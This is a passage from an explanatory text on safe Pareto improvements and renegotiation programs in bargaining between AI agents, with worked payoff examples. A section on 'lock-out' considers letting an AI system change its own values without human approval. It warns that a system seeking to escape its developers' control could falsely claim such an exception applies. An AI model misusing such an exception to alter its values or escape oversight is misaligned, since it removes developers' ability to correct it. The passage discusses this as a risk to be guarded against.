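Renegotiating after bargaining has failed avoids the problem with the coin toss in the 60–40 game, where an agent confident of winning had too much to lose by accepting. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will yield with probability 0.5, insist on slot 2 without renegotiating with probability 0.3, and insist on slot 2 but accept slot 3 as a fallback with probability 0.2. For player 1, "always slot 1" is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on its own and 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.7 with the renegotiation step. Player 1 still gets its favourite slot whenever player 2 would have yielded.

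The fourth premise matters only when player 1 is certain that no opponent will propose a matching replacement that player 1 prefers to the default outcome. If there is any chance of such a match, the renegotiation step is strictly better.

### When an opponent punishes willingness to renegotiate

Almost everything here depends on the no-punishment assumption. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a renegotiation program that finds no matching deal behaves just as its default would have, so the other player seems to have no reason to respond to it differently than to the default.

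But the assumption can fail without any hostility. Taken literally, the flexible program in the paper's own example violates it. That program checks whether the other program reads "always slot 1". If player 2 submits it without a renegotiation step, the check fails because player 1's program now also contains a renegotiation step. Player 2's program then demands slot 2, and there is no meeting. If all the opponents that player 1 expected to yield submit this program, adding the renegotiation step lowers player 1's expected payoff from 1.5 to 0.2. Player 2 could avoid the problem by checking the default inside player 1's program, but it would first have to know that programs with a renegotiation step exist.

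An opponent may also have a reason to be tougher. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that agents might base their demands on coarse facts about their counterparts, such as whether they use SPIs at all, because responding to finer details may make an agent easier to exploit. An agent that doesn't use SPIs might then demand more from those that do, perhaps because it takes their willingness to renegotiate as a sign that they fear conflict.

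The worse conflict is, the more likely punishment must be to deter player 1 from renegotiating, even though punishment also does more harm. Let m be the probability that player 2 insists but has a matching fallback, and let r be the probability that player 2 would have yielded to "always slot 1" but insists on slot 2 because player 1 renegotiates. Player 1 gains 1 unit from the renegotiation step in the first case and loses 3 in the second, so the step is worth including if m is more than 3r. If failing to meet were worth −10 instead of 0, the gain would be 11 and the loss 13, so m would need to be only about 1.2 times r.

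### A fallback that doesn't pay for stubbornness

The fallback also affects whether an opponent has a reason to be tougher. Suppose both players' functions replace a failed meeting with a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each on average. If player 2 knows that player 1 will insist on slot 1, player 2 gets 1 by yielding and 2 by refusing. Player 2 would therefore refuse, and player 1 would get 2 instead of 3 because it was willing to toss a coin. With slot 3 as the fallback, player 2 gets 1 whether it yields or refuses, so it gains nothing by refusing.

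DiGiovanni and colleagues generalise this with the Pareto meet minimum, a term they take from the economist Matthew Rabin. It is the list of the lowest payoffs that each player gets at any Pareto-efficient outcome:

mᵢ = min over efficient outcomes a of uᵢ(a).

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each player's lowest payoff among these is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1), which the players can reach by meeting in slot 3.

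A player who gives in completely lets the other have its favourite efficient outcome, but still gets at least the lowest payoff it would get at any efficient outcome. If bargaining fails and the players fall back to the Pareto meet minimum, where each gets only that lowest payoff, the player who refused does no better than if it had given in. Yudkowsky's list of fallback deals, each slightly worse for the other side, relies on a similar idea. Macé and colleagues note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that his procedure also guarantees the Pareto meet minimum when everyone follows it, but that he didn't prove that each player would prefer to follow it.

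The value of this guarantee varies greatly between games. The Costly War game in the table comes from Macé and colleagues. Two countries can divide a territory worth 100 any way they like, and war costs each of them 50.

| Game | Conflict outcome | Pareto meet minimum | Guaranteed gain over conflict, per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 60–40 game | 0, 0 | 40, 40 | 40 |
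| Nash demand game | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | None |
| Costly War game | −50, −50 | 0, 0 | 50 |
| Fearon's dispute over $100 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 | None |

The guarantee helps only when conflict is worse for a player than the worst efficient deal. It helps when conflict means mutual annihilation, which both sides would probably consider worse than surrender. It adds nothing in Fearon's dispute, because each side would rather fight for an expected $30 than hand over the whole $100. A coin toss would give each side an expected $50, which is more than a side would get by accepting a high demand. The toss would therefore reward a side for refusing such demands, and the sides would need some other reason to keep their own demands down.

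Even in the Scheduling Game, the fallback makes stubbornness less risky. Suppose player 2 thinks player 1 will yield with probability q. Without a fallback, insisting on slot 2 is worth 3q and accepting slot 1 is worth 1, so player 2 should insist only if q is above one third. With slot 3 as the fallback, insisting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, which is more than 1 whenever q is above zero. A clash is now worth as much to player 2 as yielding, so the fallback removes the loss that might have persuaded player 2 to yield.

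### Offering several acceptable outcomes

The first version of the program helps only if both players name the same replacement. If one proposes slot 3 and the other a coin toss, they get nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues ease this SPI selection problem by letting each player announce a set of outcomes it would accept instead of the default. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule called a selection function picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on. Otherwise, the default stands.

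Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to hold out for slot 2, but thinks player 2 might also accept slot 1. If player 1 announces only slot 1, it gets 3 if player 2 accepts slot 1 and 0 otherwise. Player 1 can instead announce every outcome that gives player 2 at most 1. If player 2 rejects slot 1 but similarly accepts every outcome that gives player 1 at most 1, the best outcome in both sets is slot 3, and each gets 1. If player 2 also accepts slot 1, the selection function picks slot 1, which is better for player 1 than slot 3 and no worse for player 2.

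A player can still be hurt by adding outcomes to the set it accepts. Suppose player 1 accepts only outcomes that give player 2 at most 0.5, and player 2 accepts a lottery that gives player 1 1.5 and player 2 0.5. If player 1 adds slot 3 to its set and player 2 accepts that too, the selection function might pick slot 3, and player 1 would get 1 instead of 1.5. Each player's set therefore has to depend on the other's program, so that player 1 can include an outcome against some opponents and not others.

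What player 1 should add is its Pareto meet projection. Let a be the outcome that player 1's program would otherwise have reached against this particular opponent, after any renegotiation. The projection contains every outcome in which

- player 1 gets at least the larger of m₁ and u₁(a), and
- player 2 gets exactly the larger of m₂ and u₂(a).

If the players would otherwise have failed to meet, player 1's projection consists of slot 1, slot 3 and lotteries between them. Player 2's consists of slot 2, slot 3 and lotteries between them, so slot 3 is in both projections. If they would otherwise have reached (1.5, 0.5), player 1's projection runs from (1.5, 1) to (3, 1), so player 1 doesn't risk getting less than 1.5.

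The main theorem is that a player never lowers its expected payoff by adding this projection, provided it believes the other player won't punish it for doing so. If player 2 accepts nothing in the projection, the result stays the same. Otherwise, the new result is at least as good for player 1, because everything in the projection is. If both players add their projections, the sets always overlap, and each player gets at least its Pareto meet minimum. Rabin had shown that players who talk before a game get at least this much if they know each other's strategies, but may get less if they don't. DiGiovanni and colleagues obtain the guarantee even when players are mistaken about each other's programs.

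The players still have to use the same selection function, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no reason to fight over which one. If a function favours player 1, player 2 can announce a narrower set, so that the function has less to choose from. If the players could reach a result under one function, they can reach it under any other by announcing only that result. They should therefore expect to do equally well under any function, provided they expect each other to adjust their sets this way.

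The function must also meet a condition called transitivity. If the players add outcomes that both consider at least as good as the current selection, the new selection mustn't leave either of them worse off. Otherwise, player 2 might have a reason not to add its projection, because doing so could lead the function to pick something that favoured player 1.

A player could also use the same argument to justify adding only its own favourite outcome, since that can't hurt it either. If both players did this, their sets might never overlap. But a player who is indifferent should add the rest of the projection too. If there is any chance that the other player will accept slot 3 but not slot 1, player 1 strictly gains by including slot 3.

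### Why the players can't guarantee themselves more

Slot 3 is wasteful, because a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each player 2 on average. But if a player offers more than the projection, the other has a reason to hold out. If player 1 adds the coin toss to its set, a player 2 who would have accepted slot 1 can remove slot 1 from its set and get 2 instead of 1. Player 1 then gets 2 instead of 3, so it can no longer assume that player 2 won't punish its offer.

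A player's beliefs can also make a larger offer unattractive. Suppose player 1 is almost certain that player 2 will accept slot 1 if bargaining fails. Player 1 then does best by offering player 2 no more than 1. If player 2 believes the same about player 1 and slot 2, neither offers more than 1 and they meet in slot 3. Each has chosen the best program given its beliefs, but both are mistaken.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that repeated renegotiation doesn't always fix this, even if the players have to improve on the previous outcome in every round. Suppose there are ten rounds. Player 1 expects player 2 to let it have more each time, so it offers player 2 only 0.001 more in each round, expecting to finish with 2.99 for itself and 1.01 for player 2. If player 2 has the same plan, they improve on the outcome ten times and finish with 1.01 each. For any fixed number of rounds, the final gain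 over the Pareto meet minimum can be arbitrarily small, depending on the players' beliefs.

This result means that no higher guarantee can hold for all the beliefs that the theorem allows. Players may not usually get so little, and those with more accurate or less optimistic beliefs could do much better.

### A flaw in the published algorithm

The set-based version of the program (Algorithm 2 in the paper) has a known flaw. A player that adds its projection offers the Pareto meet minimum as a fallback to any opponent using the same general type of program. The opponent then has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which credits Lukas Finnveden with the point.

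Suppose player 2 would accept slot 1 from an opponent that offered no fallback, because otherwise they wouldn't meet. If player 2 expects player 1 to offer slot 3 to anyone who renegotiates, it can refuse slot 1 and still get a payoff of 1. It loses nothing, and might gain if player 1 is more generous than expected. Player 1 gets 1 instead of 3, so it would have done better without the fallback. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but player 1 has a reason to doubt the assumption that player 2 won't punish its fallback offer.

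The proposed repair is to make the fallback conditional. Player 1's program would offer slot 3 only if player 2's program bargains no harder against opponents that offer a fallback than against those that don't. If player 2 refuses slot 1 only because of the offer, it loses the offer and gets 0, so it does better to accept slot 1. The Center thinks this repair is probably straightforward but has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

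Even if it does, the condition can only rule out programs that treat the two kinds of opponent differently. A program that refuses slot 1 from every opponent would satisfy the condition, even if player 2 chose that program because it expected most opponents to offer a fallback.

### What the model idealises

Each program must be able to read the other's code well enough to recognise it as a renegotiation program, find its default and work out what the two defaults would do against each other. For the conditional repair, it would also have to check how the other program would have treated a different opponent. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that agents that are less able to commit could still use some of these ideas. For instance, countries could pass climate laws that bind them only if other countries pass certain laws. But a law rarely specifies what the country would have demanded if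 no fallback had been available. The Center on Long-Term Risk is investigating whether an AI system with a surrogate goal could avoid this difficulty, since others might need to verify only the change in its goals.

The theorem assumes that the players submit their programs simultaneously, without seeing each other's. Looking first can backfire, as an example in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* shows. Bob can look up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own, which makes him more likely to choose a compatible demand. Alice therefore has a reason to write a program that demands more if Bob has looked. If player 1 submits its program first, its willingness to renegotiate might also reveal private information to player 2. In unpublished work on players who move in turn, Macé and colleagues add a condition called participation independence, which requires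 a player's demands to be the same as if the other side had been unwilling to renegotiate.

Macé and colleagues also require each agent either to believe that its own commitment is negligible evidence about what others will commit to, or to ignore such evidence. Two copies of the same AI system might not meet this condition.

The theorem assumes complete information: each player must know what every outcome is worth to the other to work out the Pareto meet minimum. If player 1 didn't know player 2's payoffs, player 2 could claim that slot 1 was worth nothing to it and that it would rather have no meeting than waste the time. Player 1 might then offer more than it needed to. The published theorem doesn't cover such cases, but Macé and colleagues expect that DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices, which disclose private information only on agreed conditions, would extend the result to them.

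The theorem holds for any number of players, but they renegotiate only if every player submits a renegotiating program and all their sets share at least one outcome. If one of ten players submits an ordinary program, all ten get the default outcome, even if the other nine have agreed on something better.

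## Incentives to stay out or to demand more

An SPI leaves every agent at least as well off if all of them adopt it and otherwise bargain as they would have without it. But an agent may still not want to adopt it, because doing so may change how the others bargain.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two ways taking part could backfire. Another participant may bargain harder because a clash would now harm it less, or an agent that stays out may bargain harder against those that take part. Even if neither happens, the agents may insist on different SPIs, which is the SPI selection problem.

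### Cheaper conflict, higher demands

Suppose A and B are playing the 60–40 game, and each thinks the other will ask for 40 with probability 0.6. They consider an agreement that would replace the usual clash, worth 0 to each, with a milder one worth 20 to each. The table shows A's expected payoff from each demand.

| A's demand | If a clash is worth 0 | If a clash is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
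| 60 | 0.6 × 60 = 36 | 36 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 |

Without the agreement, A and B each ask for 40 and get it. With the agreement, both ask for 60, clash, and get 20 each. If their demands were fixed, the agreement would be an SPI, since it would only raise the payoffs from a clash. But here it also changes their demands, which halves what they get. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people insured against a loss take less care to avoid it.

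An agent may refuse to take part if it foresees that the agreement will lead the other agent to demand more. Suppose B will demand 60 with or without the agreement. Without it, A would demand 40 and B would get 60. If the agreement leads A to demand 60 as well, their demands are incompatible and B gets 20.

A better fallback limits the damage. If each side gets 40 from a clash, which is the Pareto meet minimum of this game, both can demand 60 and still get as much as if both had demanded 40. But if B would have got 60 without the agreement, it now gets 40, so it still has a reason to stay out.

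B could instead take part only if A demands no more than it otherwise would have. If A raises its demand to 60, the agreement lapses and a clash is worth 0 again. Demanding 60 is then worth only 36 to A, so A still demands 40. This solves the problem if B can tell what A would have demanded without the agreement.

### Agents that stay out

Such a condition doesn't protect A from an agent that has no interest in the agreement, because A can't deter that agent by withdrawing a fallback it doesn't want. Suppose A demands 60 and is willing to take part. If B stays out, takes A's willingness as a sign of fear and demands 60 instead of 40, they end up in a real conflict and both get nothing.

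Whether A should take part therefore depends on how likely it thinks such outsiders are. DiGiovanni and colleagues exclude them with the no-punishment assumption.

Such outsiders may be rare because, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a counterpart that demands more from a renegotiation program than from its default disqualifies itself from the renegotiation. This gives an agent that wants the fallback a good reason to keep its demands down, but it doesn't deter one that would rather gamble on its counterpart giving in.

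An agent might also stay out on principle. If Bob wants to bargain as though he moved first, he might ignore every SPI Alice offers, reasoning that responding would mean moving second. The Center doesn't find this argument compelling on its own. Bob may have good reason not to adapt to Alice's demands, but it isn't clear why he should expect to do worse by responding to any information at all about her program.

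Vojta Kovarik pointed out in 2021 that an agent in a repeated relationship might also turn down an SPI that would benefit it, hoping for a more favourable one next time. In the 60–40 game, B could refuse a fallback worth 20 to each, hoping that A will later offer one worth 30 to B and 10 to A. If B wants its refusal to show that it doesn't fear conflict, it may have to go through with some real clashes.

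### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

An agent that worries about moral hazard wants to know that its counterpart's demands haven't risen because of the SPI. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two working definitions of this condition.

- Participation independence: the agent's demands are the same as if its counterpart hadn't taken part in the SPI.
- Foreknowledge independence: the agent's demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart wouldn't take part.

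An agent that sets its demand before it learns whether its counterpart will participate may demand a different amount than it would if it knew. In the Center's example, an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart participates, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that the counterpart would not participate.

A small game shows how this could happen. A can demand 60 or 50 out of 100. It thinks B will ask for 40 with probability 0.75 and for 50 otherwise. Demanding 50 can't cause a clash, so it is worth 50. If a clash is worth 0, demanding 60 is worth 0.75 × 60 = 45, so A should demand 50. If B takes part in an SPI that makes a clash worth 30 to each, demanding 60 is worth 45 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5. A doesn't yet know whether B will take part but puts the chance at 0.9. Demanding 60 is then worth 45 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 51.75, which is more than 50, so A commits to demanding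 60.

The table compares this agent with two others.

| How A sets its demand | B takes part | B unexpectedly stays out | A knew B would stay out | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks participants for more | 60 | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| Commits to 60, expecting B to take part | 60 | 60 | 50 | Participation independence only |
| Ignores the SPI when setting its demand | 50 | 50 | 50 | Both |

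The case for participation independence is that when A meets this condition, B's taking part doesn't make A bargain harder, so B's bargaining position is no worse than if it had refused. For example, if A has committed to demanding 60 and B asks for 50, B gets 30 by taking part and 0 by staying out.

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, participation independence holds automatically. The players choose their programs independently, so A's choice can't depend on B's, and a renegotiation program makes the same demands as its default.

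The Center says that some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important but that the precise argument for it is unclear. One advantage is that if a developer gives its AI system an SPI but keeps the system's demands as they would have been without one, it at least doesn't make conflict more likely with agents that stay out. If A commits to 60 because it expects an SPI, but B stays out and asks for 50, they have a real conflict and both get nothing. If A had never expected an SPI, it would have asked for 50 and they would have agreed.

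B may care about the condition too. It gets 30 instead of 0 by taking part, but it would have got 50 if nobody had thought of SPIs. To discourage agents from raising their demands in advance, B could refuse to take part with any agent that did. Once A has committed, however, B loses 30 by refusing, so it would need a binding commitment of its own. An agent with a policy of refusing threats is in the same position when a threatener goes ahead anyway.

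Renegotiation programs can fail this stricter test even though they pass the other one. In the Scheduling Game, the slot 3 fallback makes stubbornness less risky, so a player that knows renegotiation is available may submit a more stubborn default program. The program makes the same demands whether or not the other side renegotiates, but the player chose those demands because it expected renegotiation.

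### Choices made long before the bargaining

An agent can change more than its demands in advance. Kovarik's main objection is that SPIs work fully as intended only if everyone acts, outside the bargaining, as though SPIs didn't exist. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites this objection, Baumann's notion of threatener-neutrality and a remark by Oesterheld as forerunners of foreknowledge independence.

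Kovarik illustrates the ideal case with a story about a fairy. Several principals have sent out representatives they can no longer influence. A fairy nobody knew existed then offers the principals a contract that will replace any destructive outcome with a better one. They can safely sign because none of them could have prepared for her arrival by sending a more aggressive representative.

In another of Kovarik's examples, bandits ambush a caravan and demand a share of its goods. They can agree to come unarmed if the caravan responds to their demand as it would if they were armed. The merchant who owns the caravan gets these payoffs.

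| | Caravan gives in | Caravan resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Bandits armed** | 3 | −2 |
| **Bandits unarmed** | 4 | 9 |

When all bandits carry weapons, the merchant wants the caravan to give in. Once more than half of the bandits come unarmed, the merchant does better on average by telling the caravan to resist every time. Merchants don't have to plan this. If they copy whichever caravans make the most money, bandits first switch to unarmed ambushes, then resistance spreads among the caravans, and finally the bandits take up farming instead.

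The same logic also applies to people whose departure would hurt the merchant. Kovarik replaces the bandits with rangers who keep the forest free of monsters. Originally, the merchant and the rangers each get 3. When resistance drives the rangers out, the merchant gets −1 and the rangers get 1, so an arrangement meant to help both leaves both worse off.

Bandits who foresee that caravans will resist may never disarm. If they can visibly commit to staying armed before the merchant gives its instructions, doing so is their best choice because it forces the caravan to give in.

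Oesterheld replied that he and Baumann had been well aware of the problem. He agrees that the principals must credibly leave many things unchanged, even when they would gain by changing them. He also accepts that this is a serious difficulty over long periods. If he plans to let an AI system with a surrogate goal manage his resources in 20 years, the plan could distort many decisions he makes in the meantime, such as how to train his AI systems.

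But he thinks the assumption is realistic in other cases. An agent that modifies its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions according to the new goals. An SPI may also cover a single, isolated interaction that the principals leave entirely to their representatives. For example, two people could send lawyers to negotiate for them under a contract that pays each lawyer strictly in proportion to how well the lawyer does in the modified game. The lawyers may know that a clash would do their clients no real harm. A client can beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer has no financial reason to listen.

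The client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer. Oesterheld thinks many clients would use their usual lawyer, and doubts that people can easily tell how aggressive lawyers are. Kovarik suspects people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the caravan can promise. It could promise to respond to unarmed bandits as it does to armed ones, but this leaves it free to resist both. An SPI requires a stronger promise, to respond as it would have if nobody had ever thought of unarmed demands. Bandits who believe this promise can safely leave their weapons at home, and a merchant with a reputation for keeping it could go on meeting unarmed bandits while competitors face armed ones. Kovarik sees how someone could make the weaker promise but not the stronger one. Once SPIs are widespread, nobody may know whom the merchant would have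 hired without SPIs, or what the merchant would have told them. Kovarik considers the stronger promise more realistic for a very powerful AI system that dominates its own civilisation.

The objection is therefore most serious for firms and states that repeatedly replace their representatives and keep the ones that do best. It is weaker when someone chooses a representative only once, or chose one before hearing of the SPI.

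### Better than the default, but not better than everything

Oesterheld himself raised a different problem in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Oesterheld and Conitzer judge whether new instructions are an improvement by comparing them with the default of telling representatives to play the original game as well as they can. Even if everyone does better with an SPI than under that default, somebody might do better still with a strategy that is neither the default nor the SPI.

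The Center on Long-Term Risk restates the problem more formally. Let P be the set of default strategies that the agents might use, with each element p specifying a strategy for every agent, and let f be the change that the SPI makes. The SPI guarantees that

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every p in P and every agent i.

It doesn't guarantee that uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p′) when p′ is outside P.

In the symmetric equilibrium of the Demand Game, the SPI raised each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. But Aliceland could agree to the ban on armies and then order its commission to demand the desert every time. If Bobbesia's commission still demands it only one quarter of the time, Aliceland's expected payoff is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75. Bobbesia's is 0.25, less than the 0.75 it would have had if nobody had changed anything.

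Bobbesia can prevent this by taking part only if Aliceland's instructions match its own exactly. Aliceland can still reject the SPI and publicly commit to demanding the desert with an army. The commitment is worth 2 to Aliceland if Bobbesia backs down and −3 if Bobbesia has made the same commitment. If Aliceland thinks Bobbesia will back down with probability w, its expected value is 2w − 3(1 − w) = 5w − 3. That is more than 1 if w is above 0.8, so a sufficiently confident Aliceland will reject an SPI that is better for it than the default.

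One response is to look for an SPI that improves on any strategies the agents might start with, so that no default has a special status. DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation programs are meant to do this. Even "always demand the desert with an army" can be the default part of such a program, with a less destructive fallback if both countries make that demand. Aliceland can then combine a bold commitment with an SPI.

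This narrows the gap but makes moral hazard harder to detect. If any strategy can be the starting point, Bobbesia can't object that Aliceland has departed from the normal way of bargaining. It can only ask whether Aliceland would have picked the same starting point without the fallback, which foreknowledge independence is meant to capture.

### Splitting the decision

Oesterheld also discusses splitting the decision into parts, which he calls decision factorization. The agent decides whether to adopt a surrogate goal separately from what other commitments to make, rather than comparing complete plans for every aspect of the bargaining.

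Suppose that, in his advertising dispute with Alice, Bob decides only whether to give his agent the surrogate goal and lets the agent decide how tough to be. Giving the agent the goal then cuts Bob's average loss from $280 to $120, so he has a clear reason to do so.

If Bob decides everything at once, he will be tempted to have the agent refuse every threat to burn money. If Alice noticed, she would go back to advertising. Bob therefore does better by splitting the decision, provided Alice can see how he made it.

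But if Alice can't see how Bob chose, he still prefers the combined plan, so splitting the decision requires an explanation of why a rational agent shouldn't compare whole plans. Splitting is most convincing when the parts really are separate, for example because different agents decide them at different times.

### Surrogate goal first, demands later

Oesterheld writes that an agent should adopt the surrogate goal first and "only then decide whether to make other commitments", because whoever sets the demands must have something to lose from a conflict.

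In the 60–50 example, A committed to 60 because it valued the milder clash at 30. If A had already adopted a surrogate goal that made it consider the milder clash as bad as the original one, demanding 60 would have been worth only 45 to A, however likely B was to take part. A would then have demanded 50.

An AI developer may have to add the surrogate goal very early in development. A system's firmness in bargaining can depend on its training data, its instructions and which of several candidate models the developer chose to deploy. A developer that adds the goal at the end will have made all these choices without sharing the system's aversion to surrogate threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk is investigating which bargaining decisions developers would have to leave to successors that already have the goal. If SPIs require foreknowledge independence as well as participation independence,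 developers would probably have to leave more decisions to those successors.

The timing of commitments may also matter. DiGiovanni and colleagues assumed that all players commit at once, but an agent could announce its commitment early to influence what the others do. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the core argument for SPIs holds without this assumption, although the Center still wants to check this more carefully. If it is harder to give agents a reason to join when one of them moves first, an agent that waits too long could lose its chance of an SPI.

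An agent that rushes into a crude commitment, such as demanding 60 and accepting no substitute for a clash, may rule out any SPI. But if it puts off all commitments to avoid such mistakes, it may delay the ones that would make an SPI possible, or enter a conflict before it has implemented one. The Center warns that its own efforts to stop AI systems from ruling out SPIs could cause such delays.

### A rule against changing values

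The Center calls the loss of these opportunities "lock-out". Incentive lock-out means the agents could still implement an SPI, but earlier choices have removed someone's reason to agree to it. Setting demands before adopting a surrogate goal might have this effect. Implementation lock-out means an agent can no longer implement an SPI, even if everyone would welcome it.

A sensible safety rule could cause implementation lock-out. Suppose developers who have never considered surrogate goals forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval, because they worry its values might drift from theirs. Later, a war between AI systems wipes out humanity, but the developers' system survives. It faces threats from other systems and could deflect them with a surrogate goal, but nobody is left to approve the change.

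The Center suggests an exception that would let a system change its values if the change is to adopt a surrogate goal and the system can't consult any humans. It believes this would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems right if the system applies the exception honestly. But the system itself would have to judge whether a new goal counts as a surrogate and whether humans are really out of reach. A system that wanted to escape its developers' control would have a reason to claim that both conditions were met when they weren't, so the developers would need to define the exception narrowly.

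They could also keep the rule as it is and approve a surrogate goal in advance, while they can still examine it. Or they could give the system a concession-equivalent policy, which tells it how to respond to surrogate threats without changing what it values. This would comply with the rule, but the system might be tempted to abandon the policy once other agents began making surrogate threats, because it wouldn't mind if those threats were carried out.

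## Whether the other side can believe a commitment

A developer that approves a surrogate goal in advance still has to convince potential threateners that its system has the goal. The other proposals also depend on what the other side believes, but they don't all need the same evidence.

### Existence, permanence and response

When A announces a commitment, B can doubt three things: whether the commitment exists, whether A can reverse it, and how A would have acted if B had behaved differently. In a game of chicken, a driver may only pretend to throw the steering wheel out of the window, or may throw it out but keep a spare under the seat. B may also see A's program accept an even split without knowing whether it would have accepted less from a tougher opponent.

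| Proposal | Must B believe that the commitment exists? | Must B believe that A can't undo it? | Must B know how A would respond to other behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed demand | Yes | Yes | No, A demands the same whatever B does |
| Refusing threats | Yes | Yes | Only to the threats B might make |
| Contract with payments | Yes, but B has a copy | Yes, so A's deposit must be out of its reach | No, the contract lists the payments |
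| Promise that B can check afterwards | Yes, but A makes it openly | Breaking it must cost A enough | No |
| Program that reads other programs | Yes | Yes | Yes, but B can work it out from the code |
| Surrogate goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, A must be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to a default threat |
| Renegotiation program | Yes | Yes | Yes, including what A would have demanded without a fallback |

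Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others. A signed contract proves that A made a promise, but B can't rely on it if A can break the promise with little penalty. A deposit makes breaking the promise expensive, but doesn't show what A would have demanded without the contract.

It is also easier to show that a commitment exists than that no other commitment overrides it. For example, B may inspect a program that accepts an even split and never learn that A has made a conflicting bet with a third party.

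Renegotiation programs rely on proof of what A would have done in other circumstances. Such proof is especially hard to give, because B sees only what A actually does.

### How much a doubt can cost

A small doubt can undermine a surrogate goal, as an example with invented numbers shows. The threatener gains 100 if the target gives in, which happens with probability 0.5. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat and loses 20. The threat is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 to her.

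Suppose she thinks the target will honour its surrogate goal with probability q, and will otherwise ignore surrogate threats. If carrying out a surrogate threat costs her c, making one is worth

50q − (1 − 0.5q)c.

The table shows how low c must be for the surrogate threat to be worth 40 too.

| Probability that the target honours the goal (q) | Highest cost of the surrogate threat (c) | How many times cheaper than the original |
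|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 (equally expensive) |
| 0.95 | 14.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.85 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | No finite reduction is enough |

If q is below 0.8, the surrogate threat is worth less to the threatener than the original, even if she loses nothing by carrying it out. The target could try to make her gain from carrying it out, but then she would do so whether or not the target gave in.

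A surrogate goal can work despite more doubt when the original threat costs more to carry out. If carrying out the original threat cost 60 instead of 20, the threat would be worth only 20, and a surrogate threat that cost nothing to carry out would match that value if q was at least 0.4.

As in Bob's case, reducing what a threatener loses by carrying out a surrogate threat may also make threats more frequent. If the loss is 9.1 instead of 20, a threatener who fully believes in the surrogate goal will make such a threat whenever the probability that the target will give in is above one twelfth, instead of one sixth.

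### Waiting to see who is bluffing

A player may also doubt whether the other side's demand is final. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model bargaining in which flexible players can pretend to be stubborn. Each player has a small probability z of being stubborn, which means it always insists on the same share. A player that reveals it is flexible has in effect conceded, because the other side then has no reason to give in. Two flexible players therefore each pretend to be stubborn and wait for the other to give in.

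Suppose both demand the same share a, which is more than half, and both discount the future at rate r. A player that concedes gets 1 − a. Waiting costs it r(1 − a) per unit of time, which is the interest on the share it could already have had. If its opponent concedes at rate λ, waiting also brings an expected gain of λ(2a − 1) per unit of time, because a is 2a − 1 more than 1 − a. If the cost were higher than the gain, a flexible player would concede at once, and if it were lower, the player would keep waiting. In equilibrium the two are equal, so

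λ = r(1 − a)/(2a − 1).

If both demand 0.6, each concedes at a rate of 2r.

Suppose a deal loses 1 per cent of its value with each day of delay, and 5 per cent of players are stubborn. Two players who both demand 60 out of 100 then each concede with a probability of about 2 per cent a day. The longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn, and after 100 days its opponent puts that probability at 37 per cent. After about 150 days, all the flexible players have conceded. Only about one pair in 400 never agrees, because both are stubborn, but the delay makes the other pairs' deals worth less. The table shows how the delay grows with the demands.

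| Demand of each player | Chance that each concedes, per day | Average wait | Loss from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | About 25 days | 20% |
| 75 | 0.5% | About 100 days | 50% |
| 90 | 0.125% | About 400 days | 80% |

When both demand 60, a flexible player gets 40 on average, the same as if it conceded immediately. The loss is almost the same however rare stubborn players are. If only one player in a million were stubborn, flexible players would still concede at 2 per cent a day, but some would hold out for almost 700 days.

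Players do better if they can choose which stubborn demand to imitate. Suppose A demands 60 and B demands 70, and 5 per cent of players are stubborn. B's demand leaves A only 30, so A loses little by waiting, and B concedes immediately with a probability of 53 per cent. On average, a flexible A gets about 46 and a flexible B gets 40. If only one player in a million were stubborn, B would concede immediately 97 per cent of the time. Making the greedier demand therefore weakens a player's position. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as stubborn players become very rare, provided that flexible players have enough different demands to imitate. Two equally patient players then each get about half.

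Even a slight chance of being committed gives a player some bargaining power. In their survey *Reputational Bargaining*, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) describe a model in which a player announces its future demands and becomes bound by them with probability z. The player can guarantee itself a share of 1/(1 − ln z), or about a quarter when z is 5 per cent, against a flexible opponent whose strategy makes sense under some beliefs.

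An outside option can remove the reason to pretend to be stubborn. If each player could get 45 elsewhere, a player convinced that the other would never take less than 60 would leave rather than accept 40, so pretending would only drive the other side away. In a model by Compte and Jehiel that the survey describes, the players instead reveal that they are flexible and agree at once.

Delay is also harder to avoid when a commitment may be temporary. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, the other side has a reason to keep waiting if players who act committed for a long time and then give in are more common than players who never give in. Proof that a commitment exists is then not enough to prevent delay, because the other side is hoping it will lapse.

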